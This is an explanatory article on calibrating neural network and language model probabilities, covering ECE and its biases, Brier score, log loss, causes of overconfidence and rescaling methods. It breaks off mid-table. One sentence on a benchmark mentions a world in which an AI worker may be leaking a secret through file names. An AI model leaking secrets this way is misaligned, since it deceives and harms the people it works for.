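# Calibration of neural network probabilities and its limits for language models

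## What does it mean for a network's probabilities to be calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to answers match how often those answers are right. If it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, the forecasts are calibrated; if it rains on only 60% of them, the forecaster is overconfident. Researchers now check neural networks' probabilities in the same way that meteorologists have long checked rain forecasts. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by probability and counted how often rain followed. Rain followed eight of the fifteen (53%) that lay between 40% and 49%, so the forecasts in that range were a little low.

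### From scores to probabilities

A neural network classifier is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training procedure fits the weights to labelled examples, after which the program sorts new inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

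pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Suppose a network that sorts photographs of animals computes logits of 2 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is fox, and its confidence, the probability it gives that answer, is 0.67.

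Nothing in the formula ties that 0.67 to the world. Double the logits to 4, 2 and 0 and the order of the animals stays the same, but the confidence rises to 0.87. Only a count of right and wrong answers can show which figure deserves belief, if either does. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated the condition that such a count should meet. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

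P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A network is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, for example, we expect 80 to be correct. No finite test can verify this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped predictions of similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes these comparisons in one number.

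### The top answer, every class and the whole vector

That condition concerns only the top answer, and it can hold while the rest of the output is badly wrong. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) give a three-class example in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that fits the animal photographs. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.4 to fox, 0.3 to dog and 0.3 to cat for every photograph, but 40% of the photographs show foxes, 50% dogs and 10% cats. The classifier always answers fox with confidence 0.4 and is right 40% of the time, so its top answer is calibrated. Yet it never answers dog, the most common animal, and gives dog a probability of only 0.3 when half the photographs show dogs.

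Class-wise calibration rules this out. It requires that, for each class, a fraction p of the cases in which that class receives probability p belong to it. The strongest condition applies to the whole vector of probabilities: of all the photographs that receive exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% must show foxes, 30% dogs and 10% cats. A classifier can pass the class-wise check and still fail this one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example in which one group of cases receives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and an equally large group receives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) when the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The first class receives 0.1 in both groups, and its true frequencies, 0.2 and 0, average to 0.1, so the two errors cancel in the class-wise check.

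Whole-vector calibration implies both class-wise calibration and calibration of the top answer, but class-wise calibration does not imply calibration of the top answer. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a class-wise calibrated classifier whose top answers at confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. With two classes, all three conditions are equivalent.

The stronger forms matter when an unlikely outcome would have serious consequences. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose classifier gives a 0.9 probability that the road ahead holds no living creature. The remaining 0.1 may fall on "person" or on "animal", and the car might need to behave quite differently in the two cases, even though the top answer and its confidence are the same. But testing the whole vector requires many cases for each combination of probabilities, and Resin and colleagues judge this very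 hard to do with more than two classes. Researchers most often test calibration of the top answer, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Guo and colleagues call this weaker condition "perfect calibration", and researchers have used the phrase "top-label calibration" for two different conditions.

### Calibrated forecasts that tell nobody anything

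Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster gives 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. Another gives 50% every day, which is the base rate (the overall share of days with rain). Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use this pair to show that calibration can mean little by itself. Both forecasters are calibrated, the second because it rains on half of the days given a 50% forecast, but the second's forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

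The second forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two jobs, sorting days into bins and putting a number on each bin. The base-rate forecaster has one bin with the right number on it. A forecaster who gives 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day sorts the days perfectly but puts the wrong numbers on the bins. Wrong numbers are much easier to fix than poor sorting, since anyone with a record of past forecasts can change the labels to 100% and 0% without changing the bins. When every forecast is 50%, relabeling can't separate the wet days from the dry ones.

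The usual measure of discrimination for a classifier is AUROC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. Accuracy is separate from both discrimination and calibration. A model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which 30% of its answers are wrong.

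Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of meteorology, so one may doubt how much calibration is worth. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration cannot identify an expert, and they would judge experts by the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that penalises poor sorting as well as wrong numbers. Perdomo and Recht went further in 2025, arguing that calibration "doesn't mean much" beyond giving forecasts a shared interpretation. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, disagrees because, of two forecasters who sort cases equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. That seems right, and it means that calibration is a useful addition to discrimination but has little value on its own.

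### A property of a model and a set of cases

A single dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain. Britain's Met Office used to explain on its website that one has to look at "a long run of days" with that forecast, and the same holds for any calibrated probability. For Höltgen, predictions are calibrated over a given set of cases if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur, regardless of which ones occur.

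A model is calibrated only with respect to a set of cases, and somebody has to choose that set. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) defines calibration relative to a rule for grouping cases, and different rules make the condition stronger or weaker. Höltgen gives the example of the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors estimated for the actress Angelina Jolie, presumably from records of women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have arrived at another number.

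A predictor can also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for a small group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a medical predictor that is calibrated over the general population but not for patients with a certain history, who are too few to change the overall figure much. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 patients receive a diagnosis with confidence 0.8 and 800 of the diagnoses are right. If 50 of the patients share a rare condition and only 25 of their diagnoses are right, accuracy is 50% for them and about 82% for the other 950, but overall accuracy still matches the confidence of 0.8.

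We can require calibration within smaller and smaller groups, but only up to a point. In a group of one, the event either happens or does not, so only a probability of 0 or 1 can match it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient cares about a test's reliability in her own case, not its average reliability. Calibration only concerns reliability across a group of patients whom somebody has decided to count as similar.

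### Two kinds of uncertainty

A person who gives heads a 50% chance on a fair coin has the same confidence as a student who gives 50% to a true-or-false exam question about a chapter the student never read. Over many tosses and many such questions, both may be perfectly calibrated. Reading the chapter would settle the exam question, but no amount of study would improve the coin forecast. The coin's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the spread in the true distribution of outcomes, or of acceptable answers, and would remain for a perfect model given the same input. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's ignorance, which more data or a better model could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing whether a coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail.

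Confidence alone is not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty a forecast reflects. When the weather alternates daily, the uncertainty in the base-rate forecaster's 50% is entirely epistemic, since anyone who spots the pattern can do better, but the probability is the same as the coin's.

The boundary also depends on what information is available to the observer. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss becomes largely predictable to an observer who knows the coin's full physical state. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon predicted roulette better than chance with a device they took into casinos. This is why the definition of aleatoric uncertainty needs the words "given the same input".

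Even so, researchers have not agreed on a single measure of either kind of uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses about a coin to two, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree would call it maximal, while those who count the remaining hypotheses would call it close to zero. Conversation makes the two kinds of uncertainty even harder to separate, because the spread of acceptable answers to an ambiguous question disappears once somebody asks the user what they meant.

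### Why a language model is not an ordinary classifier

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into next-token probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

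Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner, often through reinforcement learning, which scores the network's outputs and makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely.

Each step is thus a classification with a fixed list of options. If the task is to answer with one of the letters A to D, all of calibration theory applies directly, with the letters as classes. It is harder to apply to free answers, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Rwanda, to which "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are the same answer. If a model gives the first sentence a probability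 of 0.5 and the second 0.4, neither figure is its confidence in Kigali, which is at least 0.9. Length also affects a sentence's probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, whether or not the answer is correct.

Right answers can also be hard to count. A page of biography may contain twelve true statements and three false ones, and a request for a joke has no correct reply. Measuring calibration requires a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong for each case, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that both are hard to define in open-ended text.

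### What calibrated confidence is for

Höltgen works through the decision of whether to carry an umbrella, given a rain forecast. Carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, the average annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p exceeds 0.25. This rule works only if the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose it rains after 40% of the forecasts that gave a 20% chance of rain. A person who trusts those forecasts leaves the umbrella at home, and their average annoyance on those days is 1.2 units, twice the 0.6 they would have had with the umbrella.

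The same arithmetic sets the threshold for any decision with two kinds of error. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, one should raise the alarm only when the probability is above 0.8. If that ratio changes, a user of calibrated probabilities can move the threshold without changing the model.

Many decisions based on a network's probabilities are about whether to rely on the network at all. Guo and colleagues wanted a diagnostic network to pass a case to a doctor when its confidence was low, and a car to rely more on its other sensors when the camera network could not confidently predict whether the road was clear. Some rules for making these decisions need only discrimination, the ability to rank cases by how likely the network is to be right. For example, a hospital whose doctors can review a tenth of the cases should send them the least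 confident tenth, which requires only a ranking. But a rule that sends them every diagnosis with more than a 5% chance of being wrong needs calibrated probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a language model abstain when its uncertainty is aleatoric, and that it look up documents or be trained further when the uncertainty is epistemic. When a request is ambiguous, Kirchhof and colleagues would prefer that a chatbot ask the user a question instead of abstaining, since the answer may remove the uncertainty altogether.

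## How is miscalibration measured, and can the figures be trusted?

Most measurements of calibration start from a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin, or group of predictions with similar confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) trace the diagram back to tables like Hallenbeck's, which meteorologists later drew as plots. An ordinary reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

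### The expected calibration error

The ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence in the diagram, where each bin counts in proportion to the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

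ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The model's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. This average doesn't show that the model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 10 percentage points.

### How bins distort the figure

If we put all 100 predictions into a single bin, the ECE falls by half, to 0.04, which is the gap between the average confidence of 0.78 and the accuracy of 0.74. It falls because the underconfidence at 0.6 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.9. Opposite errors can cancel this way in any bin that mixes different confidences, so with unlimited data, binning can make the ECE too low but not too high.

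The position of the bin edges also affects the ECE. Suppose again that it rains every second day, and that the forecaster who always gave 50% now gives 51% on the wet days and 49% on the dry ones. With ten bins of equal width, the edge at 0.5 separates the two forecasts. It rains on all of the 51% days and none of the 49% days, so the ECE is 0.49. With fifteen bins, both forecasts fall in the bin between 0.467 and 0.533. The average forecast and the frequency of rain in that bin are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero.

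Small samples inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions with confidence 0.8 will often get seven or nine right instead of eight. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, these chance gaps add up instead of averaging out. The expected gap is about 0.10 with ten predictions in the bin and 0.01 with a thousand. The 0.08 in the example above is partly noise, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same 100 confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.04. Narrower bins reduce cancellation but increase the noise, because each bin holds fewer predictions.

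Roelofs, Cain and colleagues studied this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They drew outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier, and computed the ECE of samples of 200 predictions with the usual 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically large although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it makes well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models look more alike than they are. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the overestimate may also differ between models, so a comparison of two models can be wrong.

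Such errors affect which correction method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on ten image classifiers. The method with the lowest calibration error was the same under ordinary ECE as under a more careful estimate, based on smooth curves fitted to the data, for only three of the ten classifiers.

### Better estimates of the same error

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of predictions produce less bias than bins of equal width. One can also subtract the error that chance would produce. For the squared gap between a bin's confidence and its accuracy, this is about a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where a is the bin's accuracy and n is its number of predictions. If eight of ten predictions made with confidence 0.9 are right, the squared gap is 0.01, but chance alone would produce about 0.018, so the bin gives no evidence of miscalibration.

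*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimate of the absolute gap used in ECE exists, even in the simplest setting. The average value of any estimate based on n right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial in the true accuracy, and a polynomial cannot reproduce the sharp corner of an absolute value. The debiased ECE in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* is therefore a heuristic.

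Roelofs and colleagues also proposed ECE-sweep, which uses the data to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-sized bins and keeps adding more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. This method agreed with the careful estimate for seven of the ten classifiers. It assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which is plausible for most trained networks but not guaranteed. In the simulations, ECE-sweep did better than the debiased estimate for miscalibrated models but worse for perfectly calibrated ones. Researchers have since applied ECE-sweep to language models, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

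Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE replaces bins with local weighted averages. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between outcomes and forecasts, giving the most weight to forecasts close to that point. It then averages the absolute values of these local averages along the scale. The weights follow a bell curve whose width the user does not have to choose. The method finds the one width that equals the resulting smoothed error and reports that number.

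SmoothECE is about 0.06 for the forecaster who gives 51% and 49%. This fits common sense better than 0.49, because moving each forecast by 0.01 would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. If d is the smallest average change that would make a set of forecasts calibrated, SmoothECE lies between d/2 and 2√d. Ordinary bins can still be better when forecasters use only round numbers. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of Finnish rain forecasts, which are in multiples of 10%, so each value can have its own bin.

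### The Brier score and log loss

The base-rate forecaster has a true calibration error of zero, but a proper scoring rule also penalises the lack of discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the forecaster reports c, the expected score is

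q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

Lower scores are better. The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (c − q)² is zero only when the reported probability c equals the true probability q, so the best forecast is q.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If we used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference and the true chance were 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.42, while a report of 1 would have an expected score of 0.30. Because lower scores are better, the rule would reward overconfidence.

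Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its expected value is −q ln c − (1 − q) ln(1 − c). Setting the derivative to zero gives q/c = (1 − q)/(1 − c), which again holds only when c = q. The amount by which a report of c exceeds the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

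KL = q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c))

Log loss penalises extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer with confidence 0.8 adds 0.64 to the Brier total and 1.6 to the log loss. At confidence 0.999, it adds just under 1 to the Brier total and 6.9 to the log loss. Log loss is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. It therefore penalises a model that rules out real possibilities, but it also lets a single mislabelled example dominate the result, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns. Honest reporting optimises both rules, so they can also serve as rewards in training.

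### What a Brier score is made of

When all the predictions in a group share the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_b/n)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (n_b/n)(accuracy_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here, a is the overall accuracy. The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, and a larger value lowers the score. The final term, a(1 − a), is irreducible and depends only on the accuracy.

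For the 100 predictions above, these parts give a Brier score of 0.0070 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.1940. Discrimination is weak because the groups' accuracies, 80% and 65%, are both close to the overall 74%. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.74 would have no discrimination but would score 0.1924, slightly better than this one.

A good Brier score does not prove good calibration, because the irreducible part usually makes up most of the score. Suppose one model is right 99% of the time and always has confidence 0.9, while another is right 74% of the time and always has confidence 0.74. The first model's Brier score is 0.018, less than a tenth of the second's 0.192, yet only the second is calibrated. When researchers score a model's confidence in its own answers, much of the difference between two Brier scores may come from a difference in accuracy.

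A neural network's confidences rarely repeat, so computing the split for one brings back the problem of binning. Berta and colleagues avoid this by treating miscalibration as the loss that relabelling the confidences could remove. In the example, changing 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.65 lowers the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.187, removing exactly the 0.0070 of miscalibration. Their method fits a relabelling function on part of the data, applies it to the rest and records how much the score improves. A function learned from limited data cannot, on average, do better than the best possible relabelling, so the estimate errs on the low side, whereas binned ECE tends to err on the high side.

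With the Brier score, this procedure gives a squared calibration error. No fixed proper scoring rule gives the absolute error that ECE is meant to estimate, so Berta and colleagues designed rules that vary with the prediction. They tested their estimator, V-ECE, on problems built from real classifiers but with known calibration errors. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators on two-class problems and the most accurate of five on problems with more classes.

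### A test with known probabilities

Real data show only one outcome per case. For example, a conference either accepts or rejects a paper, and nobody can observe whether its chance of acceptance was 60% or 90%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds three artificial worlds in which every such chance can be calculated exactly, and describes cases from them in English.

In the peer-review world, a paper has eight qualities, including novelty, technical validity and clarity, each with a level of 0, 1 or 2. A weighted sum of the levels gives the paper's score, and certain combinations of strengths earn a small bonus. A hidden random adjustment between −5 and 5, which is zero 72% of the time, then changes the total to represent the unpredictability of committees. The committee accepts the paper if the total reaches 11.5, unless the paper has a serious flaw in its validity.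 The model receives only a short memo about the paper, which also contains irrelevant details such as the number of figures.

One memo describes a theoretical paper with a sound argument, good evidence and clear writing, but little novelty and a narrow topic. The published weights give the paper a score of 12.0. The adjustment is always a whole number, so the committee accepts the paper unless the adjustment is negative. That happens 14% of the time, so the exact probability of acceptance is 0.86. In harder versions the memo omits novelty, or both novelty and validity, and the exact probability is a weighted average over all the papers that would produce the same memo. With novelty hidden, even a perfect predictor would be wrong 9.1% of the time.

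Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, eight ordinary generative models and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly. They tested the models in three worlds, which concern peer review, loan defaults, and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret through file names. Each model read 25 example memos with their outcomes and then gave probabilities for 900 new cases in each world, with some information hidden. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence from the exact probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. More expensive models were not consistently better.

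A useful baseline for these divergences is a forecaster who gives every memo the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet the benchmark's published entropies imply that its KL divergence is about 0.36 when novelty is hidden. In a separate experiment, the decision model Jev's divergence fell from 0.248 without examples to 0.203 with 50. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411, leaving its probabilities further from the truth than a constant 24.1% would have been, though its results varied considerably between repetitions. All of these figures measure how well a model learns an invented rule for yes-or-no questions, which is a narrow skill.

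The artificial worlds are perhaps more useful for checking the estimators. Dai and colleagues tested an estimate of multicalibration error, a stricter measure than ECE. It is the largest calibration gap across many overlapping groups of cases, with each gap weighted by the size of the group. The peer-review test used 53 groups, plus the whole population, and ten probability bins. The exact probabilities have a true error of zero, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size and shrank as the samples grew. A small positive error in a real model therefore doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated.

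Two methods that estimate the lowest achievable error rate by comparing each case with its most similar neighbours were also inaccurate. Even with 4,000 cases, they often gave ranges entirely above the true value. A researcher who trusted them could wrongly conclude that a model had little room to improve.

### Which figures to report together

Calibration error and accuracy are not enough to compare calibration methods. To show this, Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took an image classifier that was right 85% of the time and replaced all its confidences with its average accuracy on held-out data. They compared this with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities.

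| Treatment | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Average accuracy for every answer | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The trick has by far the best ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it removes all the information in the confidences. Both proper scores get worse as a result, although this is partly because Chidambaram and Ge split the leftover probability equally among the remaining classes. A proper score alone can also mislead. In the table, the untreated classifier has a better Brier score than the one with isotonic regression, but twice the ECE. Chidambaram and Ge conclude that researchers should report both a calibration error and a proper score.

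AUROC measures how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. A tie counts as half, so giving every answer the same confidence yields an AUROC of 0.5. In the example with 100 predictions, AUROC is only 0.59 because many right and wrong answers share the same confidence. A reader could not see this weak ranking from the Brier score of 0.194 without also knowing its components.

AUROC can also make a method look better than it is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty with several answers to each. A method that based its confidence on each question's true difficulty and ignored the answer had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, even though it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Such a method is adequate for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but useless for choosing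 among a model's candidate answers.

A useful report gives accuracy, a calibration error, a proper score and AUROC, along with the sample size, the binning method and a reliability diagram that shows the number of cases in each bin. Bootstrapping recomputes each figure on many random resamples of the test cases to show how much it varies. Researchers can also simulate outcomes, using the model's confidences as the true probabilities of being correct. The ECE on these simulated outcomes shows how much error would appear by chance even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

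Developers of language models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had included some in its GPT-4 report. Developers already mark each answer right or wrong on most of the benchmarks in those reports, so they would only need to record the model's confidence in each answer as well.

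## Why are trained classifiers overconfident, and how far does rescaling their outputs help?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks' probabilities were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. By 2017 this no longer held for the most accurate networks. Guo and colleagues compared an old and a new image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet made fewer mistakes, but its ECE was 0.165 because its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

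### How training inflates confidence

Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. ECE grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also grew when they added batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale during training, even though accuracy improved slightly. Calibration improved as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers had largely stopped using, and it kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these choices caused the overconfidence.

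"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that a network's probabilities, as measured by log loss, can get worse while its accuracy improves. During the training of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, cutting the size of the weight updates after 250 passes through the data immediately lowered both log loss and error on the test photographs. Log loss then climbed again, while the error fell further, from 29% to 27%.

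A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the earlier photograph, with logits of 2 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, is a training example that shows a fox. Doubling the logits cuts the log loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Once a network classifies nearly all its training photographs correctly, larger logits are an easy way to reduce the loss further. But if a test photograph gets the same logits and shows a dog, doubling them raises its log loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Training doesn't use the test photograph, so this higher loss doesn't stop the logits from growing.

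*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) notes that when a network can separate the training classes completely, no finite weights minimise the log loss, so training keeps enlarging the logits. In a deep network, this growth often appears as very large weights in the last layer, according to *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025).

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) followed small image classifiers through training and measured their margins. An example's margin is the logit of the right class minus the largest other logit. One training algorithm, Muon, produced unusually large margins on the training images. The resulting network was almost always confident and right on those images, so its training ECE was close to zero, but it was severely overconfident on test images. A misclassified test image has a negative margin by definition,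 and training does not correct it.

Memorisation by large networks cannot fully explain overconfidence. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression, in effect a single-layer network, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters. Calibration also does not always get worse as networks grow. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a simplified two-layer network whose calibration can be calculated exactly, and found that the calibration error changed direction as they added parameters.

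### Later image classifiers broke the pattern

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) of a ResNet. In most families, the larger models had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE) but made fewer classification errors. At equal accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets.

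The amount of training data did not explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million, 13 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspected that architecture mattered most, but the model families also differed in how they were trained, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture.

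Some newer classifiers are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet in *Beyond Overconfidence*. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling removed most of the difference, lowering the errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. Since overconfidence is common but not inevitable, a developer has to measure whether a model is over- or underconfident on the task at hand.

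### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Post-hoc calibration leaves the network unchanged and fits a function that turns its outputs into better-calibrated probabilities. The fit needs held-out data, because a network that has memorised its training examples is hardly overconfident on them. The simplest case has two classes, "yes" and "no", and a network that outputs a probability p of yes.

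Histogram binning sorts the held-out cases into bins by p and replaces every p in a bin with the share of yes cases there:

q = (yes cases in the bin) / (all cases in the bin)

Binning assumes nothing about the shape of the error, but every bin needs enough cases for a precise estimate. If the true share in a bin is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.13 with ten cases and 0.02 with 400. Binning also gives all the cases in a bin the same probability, which discards any discrimination the network had among them.

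Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It fits rising steps to the outcomes with the least squared error, merging neighbouring cases whenever the outcomes fall as p rises. If five held-out cases in order of p turn out no, yes, no, yes, yes, it merges the second and third and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few cases it overfits badly, and one later "no" in the range assigned 1 makes the log loss infinite. Centred isotonic regression joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, so most distinct inputs keep distinct probabilities.

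With more than two classes, one can fit a separate function for each class against all the others and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Each function may then have few examples of its own class to learn from. Guo and colleagues held out 5,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, or only about 50 per class. Correcting each class separately can also change which class has the highest probability, and Guo and colleagues found that binning methods tended to reduce accuracy.

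### Platt scaling

John Platt introduced a two-parameter correction in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. Applied to a network's logit z, it is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))).

One chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on held-out data. The parameter a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts them all up or down.

For example, take the model that was right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 65% of the time at confidence 0.6. Let z be the logit of its answer being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). With a = 0.43 and b = 0.45, Platt scaling corrects both errors by moving 0.9 to 0.80 and 0.6 to 0.65. Fitting two parameters takes far less data than fitting a set of bins, but it can only produce a smooth S-shaped correction. If the model were also badly off at 0.75, Platt scaling could not fix that without changing the corrections at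 other confidences.

The widely used software library scikit-learn applies the formula to the probability p instead of the logit. With this input, no choice of a and b leaves p unchanged, so this version distorts even perfectly calibrated probabilities.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the positive number T that divides every logit, and works for any number of classes:

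qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Suppose the logits are 4 for fox, 2 for dog and 1 for cat.

| T | Logits after division | Fox | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
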